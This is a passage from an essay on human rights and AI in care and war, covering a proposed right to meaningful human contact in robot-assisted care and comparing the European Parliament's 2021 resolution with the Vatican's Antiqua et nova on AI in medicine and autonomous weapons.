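All of these rules concern decisions about care, and a person whose every decision is reviewed by a competent human may still spend the day with only a robot. In 2017, *Human rights in the robot age* proposed a right to meaningful human contact. The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies the social effects of technology, produced the report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Rinie van Est, who had earlier reviewed care robots with Royakkers, co-wrote it.

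The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its assembly consists of members of national parliaments. The institute based its proposal on the right to respect for private and family life. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that the right includes forming relationships with other people. But the right mainly protects people from interference and does not necessarily require a care home to provide company, so the institute was proposing an extension of the law.

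The assembly took up the idea in April 2017 in Recommendation 2102, proposing that elderly and disabled people who receive care be able to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot. The recommendation was not binding, and the member governments have not made this choice a treaty right. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, provides that people should, where appropriate, be told when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not entitle them to deal with a person instead, and it excludes national defence.

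One objection is that such a right could limit people who would rather have a machine help them with tasks such as bathing. A rule that reserved washing for human carers would override their wishes for the sake of their dignity. The assembly's version avoids this because it requires the provider to offer human contact but lets the person receiving care decline it.

A care home can still pressure residents to choose the robot. Suppose a home with 100 residents must offer each of them half an hour of human company a day. That takes 50 staff hours, or a little over six eight-hour shifts. If 60 residents say they prefer the robot, the home needs only 20 staff hours, so managers have a reason to encourage that answer. The home should therefore ask again regularly, let residents change their minds without waiting, and use the saved hours for care.

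This right would provide time with a visitor, which the other rules leave out. It might not provide control, since the visitor may have no say over the alarm or the medication schedule. The visit would help more if the visitor could pass complaints to someone with the authority to act on them.

### Two texts on care and war

Few official texts deal with both health care and war. One is the European Parliament's resolution of 20 January 2021 on how international law applies to civil and military uses of AI. Another is *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education published in January 2025. Neither is legally binding.

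| | European Parliament, 2021 | *Antiqua et nova*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | AI should not replace human contact. People should know when a decision about them is based on AI and be able to appeal. Patients need equal treatment and protection of their data | AI should support the relationship between patients and those who care for them. Decisions on treatment must remain with people. Efficiency and cost should not be the main basis for deciding who receives care |
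| War | A person must exercise meaningful control over the choice of target and the decision to kill. Autonomous weapons without such control should be banned | No machine should choose to take a human life. States should reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and ban their use |

In health care, the Parliament accepts that AI may take part in a decision, and protects the patient mainly through information and appeal. In war, it asks for human control before the attack, because nobody can appeal against a strike afterwards. The distinction is sensible, although an appeal also comes too late for some patients. Three years later the Parliament approved the AI Act, which covers much of the civil half of the resolution but leaves out the military half.

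The Vatican's rule is almost the same for care and combat, since people may not delegate decisions about treatment or killing to machines. The rule fits the coverage cases well. The Vatican's objection to rationing by efficiency would apply to a home-care formula even if a nurse approved every result, whereas the Parliament's text would mostly require that the recipient could find out about it and appeal.

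But a strict reading would cause trouble in ordinary medicine. Some people with diabetes wear a pump that automatically adjusts their insulin every five minutes. No doctor could approve each change, and requiring approval might put the patient in more danger. The sensible reading is that the patient and doctor make the decision when they choose the pump and set its limits, and that the patient can stop the pump.

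A commander can set limits in advance, as a patient does in an advance directive, but the Vatican does not accept that argument for killing. The commander is deciding about other people, not about his own body as the patient is.
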